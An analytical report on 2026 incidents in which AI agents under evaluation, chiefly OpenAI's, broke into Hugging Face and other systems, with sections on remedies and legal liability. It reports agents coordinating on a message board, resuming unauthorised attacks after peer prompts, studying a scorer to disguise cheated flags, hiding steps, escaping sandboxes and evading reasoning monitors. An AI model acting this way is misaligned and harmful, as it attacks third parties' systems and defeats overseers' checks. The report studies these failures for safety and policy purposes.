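**Messages between agents.** In May, an agent working alone had used an exposed credential to look for a missing file on Hugging Face, so a small intrusion could have happened in July without the agents' message board. But the July attack combined the work of many agents. One asked for credentials, another found them, and a third got commands running on Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in, most of them soon after one agent confirmed a way to read files on those servers.

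Some agents also dropped their objections after receiving messages from other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This works much like a prompt injection, except that no human attacker wrote the text. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

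### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI's technical report describes agents whose goal was to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found a less direct goal. Within hours of the new board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit these flags, because the published ExploitGym paper describes a second check, on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They then put most of their effort into learning how the scorer worked, so that they could make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate. Their goal at Hugging Face was to find clues about the scorer.

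The evidence for this includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30%. Most showed both interests, with 97 showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents' motives, and they didn't have time to check its classifications in detail. Sol had also powered some of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

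OpenAI's public summary is closer to this view than its technical report is. The summary acknowledges that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of their reasoning about the scorer. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but it affects the diagnosis, because an agent that looks for an answer key is avoiding work, while one that studies the scorer is preparing to deceive whatever judges it. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent disguised some of its steps, all of which were small trials. This is deception, but it falls well short of a concealed aim, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they meant to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

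The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never made the second check, so they could have submitted their flags at once and received full marks. If they had known this, they probably would not have broken in. OpenAI would instead have recorded an inflated measure of its models' hacking ability, possibly without noticing.

Agents attacked Hugging Face even though they often acknowledged that it was out of bounds. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none alerted one. The written instructions were therefore reasonably clear, and the faulty specification was in the impossible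 tasks and in training that had rewarded agents for ignoring similar limits.

### Did the models leave their assignment?

*OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge. He said the models had followed the goal they were given in an unexpected way but had never deviated from it, and he saw no sign of scheming.

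The detailed reports came out five weeks later and mostly support him. The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass ExploitGym. But some agents that were running out of computing budget did experiments that could ruin their own attempts, because the results might help the others. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

Nobody had given the agents the aim of helping the group. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation began as a side effect of training agents to work together using an official tool. This cooperation is the closest the incident came to emergent goal-directed behaviour, but the evidence for a lasting aim is weak because the group's purpose was still to get past the scorer. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, only 21 listed helping their peers among their reasons.

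Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI is treating a deep problem as an ordinary one. OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. Mowshowitz replies that developers will never keep every impossible task out of training, that they make models persistent on purpose, and that security will sometimes fail. He thinks the underlying problem is that the models tried to cheat at all, and that blocking one method of cheating after another won't fix it.

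He is right that the conditions that led to the incident were not rare. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among tens of thousands of agents, several thousand of them received a task that no model had solved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

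OpenAI's best reply is that ordinary measures seem to work. The production set-up reduced the behaviour more than a hundredfold, and the company's later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. The hundredfold result doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz, because it compares a model with and without the production set-up, which leaves the model's tendency unchanged. The Gray Swan result is better evidence because it reflects differences between the models. But an agent doing an ordinary task is an easier case than a thousand agents sharing discoveries for days. The two sides disagree most about whether training against known kinds of misconduct also prevents new kinds, and finding out would require tests unlike anything in that training.

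### Was it an accident?

Willison called the incident "the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face". The description is accurate in that nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, but it leaves out the warnings in May and June.

The AI researcher David Krueger had objected to this kind of label three years earlier in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), which is about existential risk ("x-risk"), or threats to humanity's survival. He argues that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and excuses the people who built the system, even when they should have known better. "Misuse" suggests that someone malicious got exactly what they wanted. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from organisations that accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and neither word describes this. He prefers the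 structural view that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed, which focuses on incentives and competition.

Several readers replied that people do assign blame for accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse a company, because it suggests that no one person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. He also argued that people need some way to distinguish disasters that the developers wanted from those they didn't. Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

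The replies are convincing about the word "accident". People can call the July attack an accident and still blame OpenAI, but the word gives them no reason to ask what OpenAI's staff knew. The four failure types give them no reason to ask this either. "Specification failure" explains why the agents looked for a way to cheat, but it doesn't cover a decision to leave a test running after an alert, or to run thousands of agents without reading their reasoning.

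It is harder to show that OpenAI took the risk knowingly. The company deliberately gave sandboxed agents access to a connected service, and describes this as a balance between security and usefulness. Some employees knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not. If so, the restart was more a failure to pass on information than a decision to accept a known danger.

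### Sorting by accountability

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell offer a way to include organisations in the classification. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale AI risks by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. It borrows its form from fault trees, which safety engineers use to make sure that every possible failure falls under some branch. There are six types:

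| Type | Who is accountable, and for what |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution is mainly responsible |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect the technology to have such a large effect |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators intended a large effect, but it turned out harmful |
| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators knowingly allowed harm as a side effect of something they wanted |
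| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals used the technology to do harm |
| 6. State weaponisation | A state used it to do harm |

Critch and Russell's example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Responsibility for the Hugging Face incident was not diffuse enough for this type, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the test, built the sandbox and received the warnings. Other organisations were also involved, since ExploitGym included impossible tasks, Artifactory had unknown flaws, and Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials.

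By OpenAI's account, the incident best fits the second type, because a research model that the company never meant to release affected outsiders. It would be closer to the fourth type if the people who restarted the tests had known that agents were cooperating and getting onto the internet. Classifying the incident this way is more useful than arguing about the word "accident", because the answer depends on what those people knew, which is a question of fact. The fit is only approximate, since Critch and Russell wrote about harm to whole societies and this attack did far less damage.

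This scheme can't replace a classification by cause. The incident would belong to the second type whether the agents had learned to cheat from bad rewards or poisoned data, and an engineer needs to know which. The but-for test helps identify the cause, while sorting by accountability shows which decisions still need explaining.

Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's account of those decisions. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues covered the agents' behavior but not the company's investigation and response. More evidence may come from Alabama's attorney general, whose office has subpoenaed the company.

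## Which remedies work against which failures?

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all changed how they train or test AI agents. Some changes removed a particular cause, such as a training task that rewarded cheating. Others, such as tighter limits on internet access, reduce the damage an agent can do whatever made it misbehave. Each failure type has its own main remedies, and all of them leave something out:

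| Failure type | Main remedies | What they do not touch |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | Screening requests, banning accounts | Most harm that nobody asked for; people who run their own copy of a model |
| Data poisoning | Tracing and screening training data | Instructions that reach the model after training; flawed rewards |
| Specification failure | Repairing tasks, rewards and permissions | People who misuse a well-specified system; habits the model has already learned |
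| Emergent goal-directed behaviour | Alignment training, audits | Users who deceive a well-meaning model; rewards that keep teaching it to cheat |

### Screening requests and banning accounts

Developers screen a model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, programs that detect and block prohibited material. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Screening can therefore make jailbreaks much harder, but it helps less against a user who lies about the purpose of an ordinary-looking task.

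A ban can stop a user whose messages each looked innocent on their own, but it usually comes late. The spies whom Anthropic banned in 2025 had already broken into several organisations. A banned user can also open another account or switch to an open-weight model. Anthropic has also studied a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful uses, to separate modules that a developer can switch off. A jailbreak could not extract knowledge from a module that was off, but honest users without access to the module would lose that knowledge too.

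Classifiers built to stop hostile users sometimes stop other failures. Claude attacked real systems during four misconfigured tests with no hostile user involved, and Anthropic later found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. These classifiers detect hacking regardless of who or what is behind it. They would not have helped the furniture maker, because a payment to a stranger's account looks like any other payment.

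### Tracing and screening training data

The evidence for remedies against poisoning is thin, partly because there is no well-documented real attack to try them on. Screening means searching the training data for suspicious content, and a Claude model has already written harmful data that passes such a screen. Some backdoors may leave nothing suspicious to find. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model that researchers trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the first film's Terminator. The model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films, so a screener reading the training examples would have seen only benevolent goals.

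Tracing means recording where each batch of data came from and who could have changed it. It can help find poisoned data that looks normal. If a poisoned purchasing model misbehaved, its developer could check which invoices came from a collection anyone could edit, retrain a small model without them and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This is practical for fine-tuning, where datasets are small and come from few suppliers, but much harder for pretraining, where text comes from millions of websites. The developer also has to suspect poisoning first, and tracing does nothing against prompt injection.

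### Repairing tasks, rewards and permissions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed published account of repairing rewards on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no reviewer. The model had apparently picked up the habit from tasks that did have one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. By spring it was producing training environments (tasks together with their scoring software) faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and scores that a model could game, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

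To test the effects of the faulty environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The Hugging Face case lacked this kind of controlled comparison, which is strong evidence that flawed rewards can cause such misconduct. It is weaker evidence about how much the repairs helped, because a model trained only on faulty environments is an extreme case.

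The repairs were also incomplete because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to its own incidents.

Repairing a task can be much simpler. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm that every challenge has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection is open, whereas a stated fact that turns out to be false gives the model a reason to doubt everything else it was told about the exercise.

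How well a clear limit works depends on the model. When Anthropic reran parts of its incidents with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Similar hints that the target was real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better-written task would probably have been enough for Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed different training as well.

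Permissions are the easiest of the three to fix, because the change doesn't depend on how the model responds. At PocketOS, a narrower access token would have been enough.

### Alignment training

Alignment training uses examples, documents or rewards to shape what a model tends to do, including in situations its developers did not foresee. It is the main remedy for emergent goals because nobody assigned them, so there is no faulty instruction to correct.

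The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They began with about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but these reduced the average rate of misconduct surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

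Training on three million tokens of advice had the same effect as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. In the advice examples, a user faces a dilemma and asks what to do, and the assistant only has to answer. The effect depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

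The weaker method also gave misleading test results. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the ones in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

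Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can carry over to unfamiliar situations if the data is good enough. Their own first attempt produced the kind of poor results Lindsey describes.

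Other results are mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes having models read documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on what they had read. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents were aligned or misaligned. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues had found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and nobody has yet worked out which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

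Training seems most dependable against failures that developers can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Developers can't use this approach against an aim that nobody has noticed, because there is no benchmark for it.

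These experiments reduced misconduct in staged situations and on known benchmarks, but none of them treated a model with a confirmed aim of its own, and a concealed aim might be harder to remove. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Anthropic has since found that adding alignment tasks to reinforcement learning can substantially reduce reward hacking, but developers would still have to fix the rewards.

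### Audits

An audit tests a model for bad tendencies, usually before release. It can show developers where training has failed, but only if the tests resemble the situations in which the model will misbehave. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of its 2026 incidents because the company had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether the target was real. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

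A model that recognises an audit can also pass it without being safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's standard tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Looking inside the model only partly corrected the result, because the method left the model with some awareness that it was being tested.

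### Measures that work whatever the cause

Someone could reply that sorting failures by cause is unnecessary, because a few ordinary precautions reduce the harm from all of them. Suppose the furniture maker's agent could pay only accounts in the supplier register, and a manager had to confirm any change to the register. Suppose also that the agent ran on a machine that could reach only the bank and the company's email, and that it kept a log of everything it read and did. The $40,000 would have stayed in the bank, and the company would not have needed to know whether the cause was the clerk, the poisoned invoices, the flawed score or a tendency to hoard computing capacity.

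This view has a respectable theory behind it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recommends studying the properties of the system around an accident instead of searching for a root cause. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. If nobody can foresee every combination of faults, it makes sense to loosen the connections between parts and add several layers of protection. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly treats failure as normal in AI agents, because an agent can go wrong both when it turns a goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan.

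The incidents of 2026 support this argument. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. In the UK institute's case, a human maintainer stopped the malicious code by refusing to approve it, and that refusal would have worked whatever had led the agent to write the code. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold without any change to the model.

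The UK institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It then restricted internet access, added live monitoring of each test and changed how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It did not have to settle what Mythos 5 had believed or wanted before making these changes.

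### Where shared measures stop

Limited permissions can only take away access that an agent doesn't need. A purchasing agent has to be able to pay suppliers, so a clerk who gets a false supplier into the register can still use the agent to steal. A poisoned model could overpay a genuine supplier who planted the trigger. Isolation has a similar limit, since an agent with no outside connections can't do much purchasing. OpenAI's sandbox had an outside connection because the agents needed software, and they got out through it.

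Human confirmation depends on the person being honest and attentive. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved its main steps themselves, so another approval screen would have made no difference. An honest manager may also approve a bad payment after seeing hundreds of good ones. Data & Society points out that failures are harder to notice in a system that runs smoothly. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

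Logs help investigators afterwards, but they prevent harm only if something reads them in time. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. This works less well than it used to, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, because models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what the written reasoning contains. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties monitoring relies on were weakening faster than they had expected.

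A monitor can also miss harm by relying on what a model says about its situation. When Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public site that supplies most Python programs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking dangerous actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably.

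The larger limitation of shared measures is that they don't fix the cause. If a developer sells a model with a learned habit of cheating to a thousand companies, each has to contain it, and the least careful will probably fail. Fixing the model's training would help all of them at once. Shared measures are still the best place for a company like the furniture maker to start, because it can adopt them without finding out what is wrong with the model. The developer does have to know the cause, because retraining the model won't stop a thief, and if the model cheats because its training rewarded cheating, banning a user won't fix that.

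### An illustrative example with 100 incidents

Governments and companies have limited money and staff, so they have to decide which remedy to pay for first. In an invented example, hostile users cause 60 of a year's 100 incidents, specification failures cause 30, and data poisoning and emergent goals cause 5 each. Each remedy halves the incidents of its own type and has no effect on the others. In the first case, every incident costs one unit. In the second, an emergent-goal incident costs 50 units, while the others still cost one.

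| Remedy | Incidents of its type | Incidents prevented | Units saved if emergent-goal incidents cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and banning accounts | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Repairing tasks, rewards and permissions | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Tracing and screening training data | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alignment training and audits | 5 | 2.5 | 125 |

Screening and bans prevent by far the most incidents, and alignment training is tied for last. But if an emergent-goal incident costs 50 units and any other costs one, alignment training saves more than four times as much as screening and bans. The two save the same amount when an emergent-goal incident costs 12 times as much as any other, because preventing 2.5 emergent-goal incidents then saves as much as preventing 30 others. At 50 units each, the five emergent-goal incidents cost 250 units in total, so alignment training would save more than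 screening and bans even if it prevented just over 12% of that cost.

A shared measure that prevented 40% of every type of incident would prevent more incidents (40) and save more units (138) than any of the four remedies. But if agents pursuing their own aims could get around it, it would prevent none of their five incidents and 40% of the other 95. It would still prevent the most incidents, 38, but it would save only 38 units, far fewer than alignment training.

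Policymakers therefore need to know how often each type of failure happens and how much harm it does, and they have poor figures for both. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents in a public database in 2021 and found some malicious intent in only eight. With that mix, halving hostile use would prevent about four incidents in every hundred instead of 30. Their count predates today's AI agents, and the share of malicious cases may be much higher now. The harm from an emergent-goal incident is even harder to estimate, because nobody has confirmed one outside an experiment. Two officials could agree on every incident count and still choose different remedies if one thinks such an incident would be five times as bad as a theft and the other thinks it would be fifty times as bad.

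## Who is liable for each kind of failure?

To recover its $40,000, the furniture maker has to sue a person or an organisation, because the law does not treat the AI agent as a person and the agent owns nothing. The defendant could be an attacker, the user who typed the instructions, the developer that trained the model, or the deployer (the company that put the agent to work). Here the deployer is the furniture maker itself, so if the loss was mainly its own fault, it may have nobody to sue.

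### What a claimant has to prove

Most legal liability depends on fault, which comes in degrees. People *intend* a harm when they act in order to cause it. They *know* they will cause it when they are practically certain it will follow, and they are *reckless* when they consciously ignore a serious risk of it. They are *negligent* when they take less care than a reasonable person would, regardless of what they were thinking. Serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness, but negligence is enough for many civil claims, in which a victim asks for compensation.

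A negligent defendant is liable only for *foreseeable* harm, meaning harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated in general terms. The furniture maker would have to show only that the developer could have predicted payments to strangers, not the specific payment to account 4471. A defendant can also point to an *intervening act*, something another person did between the defendant's mistake and the harm. A stranger's deliberate crime often relieves the defendant of liability, but not if the defendant's job was to guard against that crime, as when a locksmith fits a faulty lock and a burglar gets in.

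Product liability depends on the condition of the product. A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan, so every copy has it. To decide whether a design is defective, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the plan, such as a splinter of glass in one jar of jam, and the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. As Security Boulevard's *Whack a Mole on Steroids* (2026) points out, product law assumes a defect that somebody can identify, and negligence law assumes that a human made the decision. An AI agent may not fit either assumption.

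*Strict liability* is liability without fault. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to somebody who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. Nelson's point was about carelessness, but under the traditional US rule, people who keep wild animals are generally liable for the injuries those animals cause, even if the cage was securely locked.

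### Who answers for the $40,000

The law leaves many of these questions open, so the answers below are probable rather than certain.

| Cause of the payment | Who would probably answer | What the furniture maker must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user (the clerk) | The clerk | The clerk deliberately deceived the agent to take the money | The clerk may have spent it |
| Prompt injection | The attacker, possibly the developer | Reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attack | Nobody may find the attacker, and no defence is complete |
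| Data poisoning | The attacker, possibly the developer | The model was defective, or reasonable checks would have caught the poison | The developer holds the training data |
| Specification failure | The furniture maker itself, perhaps with the developer | The developer's scoring contributed to the payment | The company's own instructions and $50,000 limit |
| Emergent goal-directed behaviour | The developer | The model had a dangerous tendency that better training would have avoided | One payment is weak evidence of a tendency |

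The clerk is the easiest defendant because the chat log contains the lie. The developer could argue that the clerk's theft was an intervening act. That argument is weaker for prompt injection, since developers know about the attack and customers rely on them to defend against it. But the furniture maker would still have to show that the defences were unreasonably poor, and a successful injection doesn't prove that, because injections can get past good defences.

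Poisoning is hard to classify under product law. A poisoned model departs from what its developer planned, so it resembles a manufacturing defect, like the glass in the jam. If a court treated it as one, the developer would be liable however carefully it had screened the data. But every customer received the same model, which is typical of a design defect. Under that classification, the furniture maker might have to show that a reasonable developer would have built the model differently. That could be very hard when there were only a few hundred bad records among millions of good ones.

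In a specification failure, the furniture maker's own decisions count against it. Suppose a jury found the company 70% to blame for its instruction about overdue invoices and its generous payment limit, and the developer 30% to blame for a score that counted any payment as a success. In California, the company could recover 30% of its loss, or $12,000. In many other states it would get nothing, because they bar claims by anyone who is mostly at fault. Either way, it would still owe the timber supplier, since paying a stranger doesn't settle the supplier's invoice. It could ask the stranger to return the money, because people paid by mistake generally have to give it back.

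Getting the money back could be harder if the agent had spent it on computing capacity. Most US states have adopted a model law under which software can make a binding contract without a person reviewing it. The hosting firm would have supplied what the agent ordered and may have had no reason to suspect anything. The furniture maker would then have to recover its loss from the developer, and show that the purchase came from a tendency in the model rather than from the furniture maker's own instructions.

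A buyer's contract with the developer may matter more than any of these doctrines. When the buyer's losses are purely financial, US courts often refuse to hear negligence and product claims against the seller, and expect the contract to settle them. Software contracts commonly limit what the seller owes. JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

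### The hacking law's intent problem

Outsiders whose computers an agent breaks into usually have no contract with its developer, so they might rely on hacking law instead. The main US federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), says the Act's main offences include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly sending code and so intentionally causing damage. Victims can also sue under the Act for their losses.

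The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fits hostile users well. The spies who used Claude in 2025 picked their targets and approved the break-ins, so it makes no legal difference that software carried out most of the work. The law fits badly when nobody asked the agent to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute. Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, as *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also argues.

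Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about prosecuting developers. They point to a clause that covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. They argue that a company might be reckless in this sense if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model a route to the internet. But the clause applies recklessness only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and it isn't when an agent goes somewhere its developer never meant it to go.

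The two cited precedents show that a defendant who intended to access a computer can be liable for unintended damage, but neither involved unintended access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. He meant it to enter other people's computers, but it did more damage than he had wanted. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim that the carmaker had harmed a customer's vehicle with a remote software update, which Porsche meant to enter the car. OpenAI deliberately set its agents to work on hacking, but there is no evidence that anyone there meant them to enter Hugging Face.

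In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This may lead to more investigations, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on 30 September that if someone took the reports on the Hugging Face hack and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result "would read like a criminal indictment". An employee can intend a break-in, and US law often holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in their work. But the law has no settled rule for treating an AI agent's written plans as the company's intent.

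Ohm told the senators that victims might still succeed with state negligence or product-liability claims, or with actions under laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him praising the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable". But he told Liu that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that he would prefer a clear statute. For the worst cases, in which an agent kills or injures somebody or damages critical infrastructure, he suggested that Congress consider strict liability.

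### Do repeated incidents create knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, suggested to Johnson a way around the intent problem. The first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it had not known this was possible. Kajunju argued that after several incidents, no company can say this, and another hack would be at least "knowing".

This argument is stronger for negligence than for criminal liability. Repeated incidents make the next one foreseeable, so a developer that runs the same kind of test without better isolation would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care, and might even be reckless. But a developer can know that agents sometimes attack outsiders without being practically certain that a particular test will lead to a break-in. If it has added monitoring and closed the known routes to the internet, it could reasonably believe that it had solved the problem.

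OpenAI's liability depends a lot on what its staff knew before the July attack. According to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), outside researchers later found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. If employees knew about this at the time, the company could hardly describe the July attack as a surprise, but if they found out only after that attack, the May incidents are weak evidence of its state of mind in July. By OpenAI's account, some employees knew about the agents' message board in June, but the leaders of the July response did not. A court might have to decide whether it can combine different employees' knowledge, and US courts disagree about when they may do that.

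### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did so on 29 September in a California state court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, and courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. The central allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control.

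LASST bases its case on California's computer-crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law, so it doesn't need the CFAA. It objects to practices such as disabling the agents' safeguards and giving them tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

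The suit also relies on a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A company therefore can't avoid liability by treating its agent as an independent person whose intervening act caused the harm. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew, and the law doesn't stop OpenAI from replying that its staff didn't know, because that reply doesn't rely on the agents' autonomy.

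Another problem for LASST is that the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. One of the first disputes is likely to be whether that is enough to let it sue. No court appears to have ruled by early December.

### Senator Hawley's proposal

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, that is strict liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is narrower. It would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

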